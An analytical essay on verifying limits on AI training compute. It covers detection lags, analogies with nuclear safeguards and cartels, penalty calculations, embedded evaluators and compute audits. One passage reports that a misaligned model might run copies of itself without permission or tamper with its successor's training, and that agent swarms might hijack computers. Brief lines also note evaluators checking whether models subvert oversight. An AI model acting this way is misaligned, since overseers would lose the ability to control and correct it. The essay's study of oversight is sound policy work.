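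An inspection may also end without a clear answer. In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators considered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Signatories who needed proof before acting still couldn't have acted on this verdict, which came 16 weeks after 15 July.

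### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how quickly they need to detect a violation. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons may still hold plutonium and enriched uranium for civilian purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert any of it. The standard agreement between a country and the agency gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) traces the timely detection objective through 40 years of practice.

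The IAEA judges timeliness by conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion takes days for plutonium metal and months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's glossary, which sets the detection time at approximately the conversion time. Conversion time excludes moving the material to the workshop and assembling the weapon, so if inspectors detect a diversion right at the deadline, other countries have only the time those two steps take to respond.

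The glossary also allows longer detection times for a country where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. An AI agreement could likewise allow more time between checks on a company if an outside inspector had already established that the company had no hidden training runs.

For a training limit, detection is timely if it comes before the violator has gained something that a response can no longer take away. There are three such deadlines, and they start at different moments:

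- **A lead over competitors.** The violator starts winning customers with the stronger model at release, so time spent in secret does not count against the rivals.
- **Faster research.** The company can put the model to work on its successor as soon as it is good enough, which may be months before release.
- **Irreversible harm.** A dangerous model could attack outside computer systems, or a thief could copy it, at any time after it acquires the relevant abilities. That could happen before training ends.

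The nuclear comparison fails when the concern is that a company will use its model for research or to cause harm. Diverted plutonium must still be built into a weapon, whereas a trained model is ready to use, so its conversion time is close to zero. Even if the company later deleted the model, it would keep the discoveries it had made with it.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If GPT-4 was already the best model in the world when it finished training, OpenAI's real lead was about 19 months, and its competitors could measure only the last 12.

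These figures describe how long a single model leads. A company that keeps replacing its own best model can stay ahead for much longer. OpenAI announced o3 three days after Epoch AI's release date for o1, so it already had a stronger model when o1 had only just come out. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later.

A breach could also give a company a larger lead than usual. Forecasting AI Futures judged that Mythos Preview represented over eight months of progress, though it came out only two months after Opus 4.6. It warned that Anthropic's internal benchmarks may have exaggerated the jump.

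### METR's estimate of the research speed-up

The value of a few months of secret use depends on how much AI speeds up research. METR studied this at Anthropic by interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

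The published evidence is mostly about Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

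METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, an increase of two thirds. That increase comes from all the AI Anthropic uses, so a single forbidden model would probably add much less. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing items. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a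 planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies but does receive access and free tokens from them.

Even with these gaps, METR's assessment revealed an acceleration in progress before rivals could have recognised it from releases alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

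If METR's central estimate is right, delays in detection have also become more harmful, because a nine-month lag now covers as much of Anthropic's progress as an 18-month lag did before October 2025. Improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss has sped up by even more, though part of that may be catching up.

### Two timelines for the same breach

Suppose a company trains for 90 days and ends at 3 times the permitted compute. It crosses the limit after one month and finishes two months later. Suppose also that rivals need one month after release to produce a usable estimate, and that an inspection then takes three months, about as long as METR's. The one-month estimate is optimistic for training compute, given how long outsiders took with GPT-4. The only difference between the two timelines is when the company releases the model:

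| Months after crossing the limit | Release one month after training | Release nine months after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends | 2 | 2 |
| Release | 3 | 11 |
| Usable estimate | 4 | 12 |
| Agreed finding | 7 | 15 |

With the early release, the company has the finished model for five months before anyone can establish the breach, and with the late release it has 13 months. If the model makes the company's research 25 per cent faster than permitted models would, by then it has gained about five weeks of progress in the first case and more than three months in the second. Three months is about as long as o1 led the index. The calculation leaves out compounding, so the gain would be larger if the company used the extra progress to build better research tools.

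Amodei's proposed waiting period would help if the model were released early. If the company had to wait 90 days before using the model in its own research, rivals would have their estimate, though not the finding, a month before that use began. If the release were delayed nine months, internal use would begin six months before it. In either case, an inspector would have to enforce the wait, because a company that ignores a training limit would probably ignore a waiting period too.

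A late release also makes the model look less suspicious. Tripling training compute adds 4.4 ECI points, which the field gains in under four months at its recent pace. A model that would have stood out when it finished training could look ordinary, or even slightly weak, nine months later. The rare-facts evidence should fade more slowly, but it would show only that the model was large, and by then more of its competitors might be large too.

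The company loses sales while it delays the release, and customers may no longer want the model by the time it comes out. This would discourage a violator that planned to sell the model, but it would matter much less to one that wanted it for research, especially if that violator could distil what it had learned into a smaller, compliant-looking product and sell that in the meantime.

### Models that companies never release

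If the company never releases the model, the last two stages never begin. Outsiders cannot check the model's price, measure its speed or query it, so the detection lag is indefinite unless the information gets out some other way. Anthropic's "Unreleased 2022" shows how long a developer can go without selling a model it has trained.

Voluntary disclosure can be quick. OpenAI's chart of 22 November showed the loss of a model from the same month. But a company is very unlikely to volunteer a figure that proves it broke an agreement, and leaks are too irregular to rely on.

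Inspectors don't have to wait for a release. Anthropic gave METR its internal models' benchmark scores and data on the compute it used for pretraining and RL. METR published Model 4's score within about two months after training ended, when outsiders had no product to test. In the early-release timeline above, rivals would reach a finding five months after training ended.

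## Whether detection after release can deter a breach

Drivers slow down for speed cameras even though the fine arrives weeks later. In the same way, a finding that comes too late to stop a forbidden training run could still discourage a company from starting one, as long as the company expects the penalty to cost more than the run will earn. A sceptic could argue that this won't work for a training limit:

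1. A company breaks the limit while it is training a model.
2. Its rivals learn of the breach only from a model it releases.
3. By the time they can respond, the company has made its gain or the model has done its harm.
4. No later penalty outweighs that gain.

If all four premises are true, checking released models doesn't deter anyone. The premise that the breach happens in training is hard to dispute, because the limit applies to training. Companies could agree to limit what they sell instead, so that a breach would produce evidence the day it happened. But then any of them could train a model of any size and keep it for its own research. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

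### Signs of a run before release

A big training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a site that can power them, and people who know what the chips are being used for, so rivals might hear of it early.

Only a few companies make the chips, so outsiders can estimate how many each AI company has bought. Such estimates would expose a small company that suddenly bought 50,000 of them. They are much less useful against a company that already has the equivalent of a million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in three days without buying any more. A site's total power use has the same weakness, because chips also draw a lot of power when they serve customers.

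Inspectors can learn more from the current flowing into each chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of this current with a coil around the supply cable. A program learned what the current looks like when a chip is idle or answering users, and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator mixed forbidden training with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 30,000 chips would raise about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

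The permitted work in Kimpson's study included no training. A company under a training limit may train up to that limit, and the current would not show when its total training exceeded the limit. The method is better suited to catching training on chips that a company has declared for customer use. It also needs a recording made while the operator runs only permitted work. When the operator secretly trained during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm.

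An employee is probably the best early source, but outsiders can't easily confirm one person's account, and giving it may break a confidentiality agreement.

The sceptic can accept all this and reply that the signs visible from outside justify suspicion but not a finding of a breach. Stronger evidence, such as current readings or job records, requires someone inside the data centre. A rival with an inspector there no longer relies on released models, so the objection supports inspection more than it supports checks after release.

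### Whether a violator has to release its model to profit

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but can each gain by secretly charging less. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) argues that other members can detect cheating because the cheat profits only by winning customers, and the firms that lose them notice. Stigler calculated how many extra sales a cheat could win before the shift looked too large to be chance. He also observed that secret price cuts work best in deals with a few large buyers, since no firm can advertise a lower price to thousands of buyers without rivals hearing about it.

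A company that trains a forbidden model to sell it is in much the same position as Stigler's price cutter. It earns nothing from the model until release, when its rivals can also start testing it. If rivals need one month to make an estimate and an inspection takes three more, the company gets four months of sales before a finding, however long it kept the model secret.

A sceptic could reply that a forbidden model can be valuable without customers. If a company uses it only to speed up research, no rival loses sales that could be traced to it, so Stigler's method can't detect the breach. The company could also offer the model privately to a few large customers under confidentiality agreements, much as Stigler's price cutters would.

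A model can also do harm without being released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while a company uses it internally, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that testing the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. A company that kept such a model secret for nine months could cause that damage before rivals had anything to test.

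The sceptic's third premise therefore holds for a company that wants faster research, but it is much weaker for one that only wants sales.

### Penalties that come later

A later penalty could still outweigh what a company gains from the breach. A government could fine the company, an agreement could set the damages in advance, and other companies could stop sharing safety research with it.

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined such penalties for arms treaties. According to the abstract of his 1960 RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the risk of detection may not deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. Iklé developed this idea in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts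 the article's warning that a country will not be deterred if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. Iklé therefore wanted governments to study how a violator might escape punishment, as well as how it might escape detection.

He distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty. He thought these deterred poorly, because a violator gains if it isn't caught and is no worse off than before if it is. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, but the countries that take them have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

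Iklé doubted that countries would accept that burden. The injured country might not want to endanger its other plans over a violation it could no longer undo. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. AI companies could be similarly reluctant to respond to a violation, because they buy computing power from each other's investors, sell to the same governments and may need each other's support for the next agreement.

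Roberts was somewhat more hopeful 40 years later. Treaties had gained permanent bodies to handle disputes, and the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions about its nuclear programme. But Roberts found that countries showed little interest in punishing violations that didn't threaten them, and that allies often disputed American evidence. For example, the Reagan administration failed to convince many of them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts suspected that some governments found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in the penalties.

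A government can also take years to admit a breach, even when the evidence is solid. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was impossible to move, but Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. An estimate of a model's training compute would be much easier to dispute than physical evidence like this.

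### How large the penalty would have to be

A simple calculation shows how quickly delay raises the penalty needed. Suppose the forbidden model is worth b a month to the company, and the gain lasts for T months, after which its rivals have either established the breach or caught up. The company values later money less, at a discount rate of r a month. The gain is then worth this much at the start:

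b × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With probability q, rivals catch the company and it pays a penalty P at the end of the T months. The expected cost, valued at the start, is:

q × P × e^(−rT)

Complying is at least as profitable as cheating when the expected cost is no smaller than the gain. Rearranging gives:

P ≥ b × (e^(rT) − 1) / (qr)

With a discount rate of 2 per cent a month and an even chance of punishment, a three-month lag requires a penalty of about 6.2 months' gain, and a nine-month lag about 19.7. Here T starts when the company can first profit from the model, not when it crosses the limit. The table gives the minimum penalty, in months of gain, for three values of q:

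| Lag | 90% chance of punishment | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4 | 6.2 | 30.9 |
| 4 months (a model that earns only from sales) | 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.6 |
| 5 months (research use, early release) | 5.8 | 10.5 | 52.6 |
| 9 months | 11.0 | 19.7 | 98.6 |
| 13 months (research use, late release) | 16.5 | 29.7 | 148.5 |

For a model worth $100 million a month, a penalty of 19.7 months' value would be about $2 billion. A large AI company could pay that, so the penalty is at least possible.

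A 50 per cent chance of punishment is an optimistic assumption. Rivals have about that chance of detecting a breach at three times the limit if their estimates are accurate to within a factor of three and they conclude there was a breach only when an estimate exceeds three times the limit. If only half of those findings led to a penalty, q would be 25 per cent and every figure in the middle column would double.

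The formula also assumes that the gain stops after T months even if nobody catches the company. If an undetected company kept profiting for a full year, the minimum penalty for a three-month lag would rise from 6.2 to 14.4 months' gain.

The formula doesn't fit breaches in which a model does irreversible harm. Most of the loss falls on other people, so a penalty that matches the company's gain may be tiny compared with the damage. If the company doesn't expect the harm, the threat of a penalty for causing it would have little effect on its decision to train.

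A lead in AI research poses a different problem because the monthly gain may grow as the company uses the model to build better ones. If it grew by 10 per cent a month, a nine-month lag with an even chance of punishment would require a penalty of about 31.6 times the first month's gain, instead of 19.7. If a company thought the breach gave it a one-in-ten chance of a dominant position worth ten times its current value, the expected gain would equal its entire current value. With an even chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be twice that, which the company could not pay, and if it did become dominant, there might be nobody able to enforce the penalty.

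### What a rival could do after detecting a breach

A rival can **publish the evidence** at once, without going to court or getting anyone's permission. The violator might then lose some customers, staff and political goodwill. But the accusation would come from a competitor, which might make it less credible, and publishing the method would help the next violator evade it. The accusation might even attract some customers, because it implies that the violator's model is more powerful than its competitors' models are allowed to be. Iklé's doubts about public opinion apply here too.

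As a restorative response, the rival could **resume its own training**. The threat is believable because the rival probably wanted to train a larger model anyway, but it gives the violator little to fear. If the rival waits for an agreed finding before starting a 90-day run, it finishes eight months after the violator did in the early-release case and 16 months after in the late-release case. Meanwhile, the violator can keep improving its model. Resuming training also abandons the limit, so the public loses whatever protection the limit provided.

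A company that regrets signing the agreement has a motive to accuse its rivals, since a finding of breach would release it from its own obligations. That makes false alarms especially dangerous. If rivals checked 20 compliant models a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, and one accusation ended the agreement, the agreement would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving two years.

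Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed the same danger in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Each firm in their model knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price could result from overproduction by another firm or from a fall in demand. When the price drops below a set trigger, the firms therefore all go back to competing for a fixed period, then return to restricting output. Under suitable conditions no firm gains by cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms fight these wars even though they know nobody cheated, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

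A training agreement could copy this rule by suspending the limit for three months after an alarm instead of ending it for good. If there were an average of one false alarm for every year the limit was in force, it would be suspended about a fifth of the time. But a cartel can undo a price war by raising prices again, whereas companies would keep any models they trained during the suspension, and three months is long enough for each of them to complete a 90-day run. An automatic inspection would be a better response to an alarm. It would take some of the accused company's time and reveal some of its secrets, but the limit would stay in force if the alarm was false.

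Unlike a competitor, a regulator with the right powers could demand records, impose a fine and order the company to stop using the model, including for research. But the training limit would first have to be written into law, and the White House Accord creates no legal duty to keep to one. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would combine testing and auditing with evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI development. Until something like it passes, a regulator could act mostly on false statements. Companies that wanted a penalty sooner could each deposit money with a third party and agree to forfeit it if an arbitrator found a breach. The formula gives a rough estimate of the deposit needed.

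### Evaluators inside the companies

All these responses would work better if the breach were found before the model was finished. A company that has to abandon a training run halfway gains nothing from it and loses the money it spent on computing.

Amodei called evaluators with ongoing access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings,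 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Like an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
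| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training checkpoints, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and has to confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

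*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

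For a training limit, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because a forbidden model is likely to be internal-only. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another route, in which the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and Transluce can raise concerns with that committee directly. The committee could stop a run, but OpenAI's competitors would not necessarily hear about it.

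The assignments are also poorly suited to detecting a breach, because nobody has asked the evaluators to add up the compute. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run so far, and Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert oversight. An evaluator doing this work might still notice that a run was far too large.

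METR has already seen data on training compute at Anthropic, which describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without giving away what they covered. The political scientist Jane Vaynman and her co-author identify a similar conflict as the main obstacle to arms control, since monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored country's security. They find evidence of this conflict in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War and in the arms competition between the world wars.

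A training limit has an advantage here, because rivals need to know only whether each run stayed below it. An evaluator could check the records and publish a yes or no answer. The agreement would have to forbid the company from redacting that answer.

### Accounting for all the compute

An evaluator can check only the runs it knows about, but the job logs Dean and Larsen propose would cover everything a company's chips do. The company would classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, 64 per cent of the compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19 per cent to serving customers, and 4 per cent to safety research and other work that doesn't advance capabilities.

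The scheme is designed to cap capabilities research as a whole, and the published totals would not reveal a breach of a limit on single runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 33,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, or 3.3 per cent of the computing power of a company with a million H100s. The company could correctly log the run as capabilities research, and it would not stand out within the 64 per cent in that category. Only an auditor who added up the jobs belonging to each model would find it.

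Disguising the run as safety research would be harder. For each disclosure, the auditor would randomly pick, for example, 30 projects from outside capabilities research for the company to describe, with the odds weighted by the compute each project used. A project that used a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research would have a 96 per cent chance of being picked. The forbidden run in the example would account for most of that compute, so it would almost certainly be picked, though the company could still describe it falsely.

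Dean and Larsen consider the basic version "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown. The risks they list include deceptive executives, computing done outside the company and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

Whether the 6 per cent error they hope to reach with stronger auditing is small enough depends on what it is a percentage of. If it applies to one model's total, an auditor could detect fairly small breaches. If it applies to all the company's compute, which is what the disclosures measure, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them. In 90 days, those chips would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, enough for a complete training run above a limit of 10^26. An audit accurate enough to enforce a cap on the research budget could therefore still miss a model that exceeds the limit.

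In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor must confirm both that the company's visible chips are doing what it claims and that it has no others. He argues that almost any limit fails without both checks, including a mandatory wait before a company uses a new model internally, because the company could run the model on unmonitored chips.

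Dean and Larsen also want companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be held responsible for a lie. The requirement would make concealment a separate offence that is easier to prove than excessive training, but it wouldn't prevent a breach that the leadership had decided on.

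David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy. David suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### Released models as a cross-check

Audits can fail too. A company may deceive the auditor or train on chips that never appear in the logs, and its rivals may not trust an auditor it helped choose. A released model gives rivals some evidence that doesn't pass through the auditor. If the model recalls far more rare facts than a model of the size reported in the audit should, the auditor has reason to recheck the records.

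Testing released models would also raise the chance of catching a violator that evades the audit. Suppose an auditor catches 80 per cent of breaches, and tests of the released model catch half of the rest. The overall chance of detection rises to 90 per cent, and with a five-month lag the minimum penalty needed to deter a breach falls from 6.6 to 5.8 months' gain. The improvement would be smaller if the same breaches tended to escape both checks, as they would when a company trains a forbidden model on hidden chips and never releases it.

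The prospect of tests after release may be enough to deter a company that trains models mainly to sell them. The auditor's logs are better protection against a company that wants a model for its own research.
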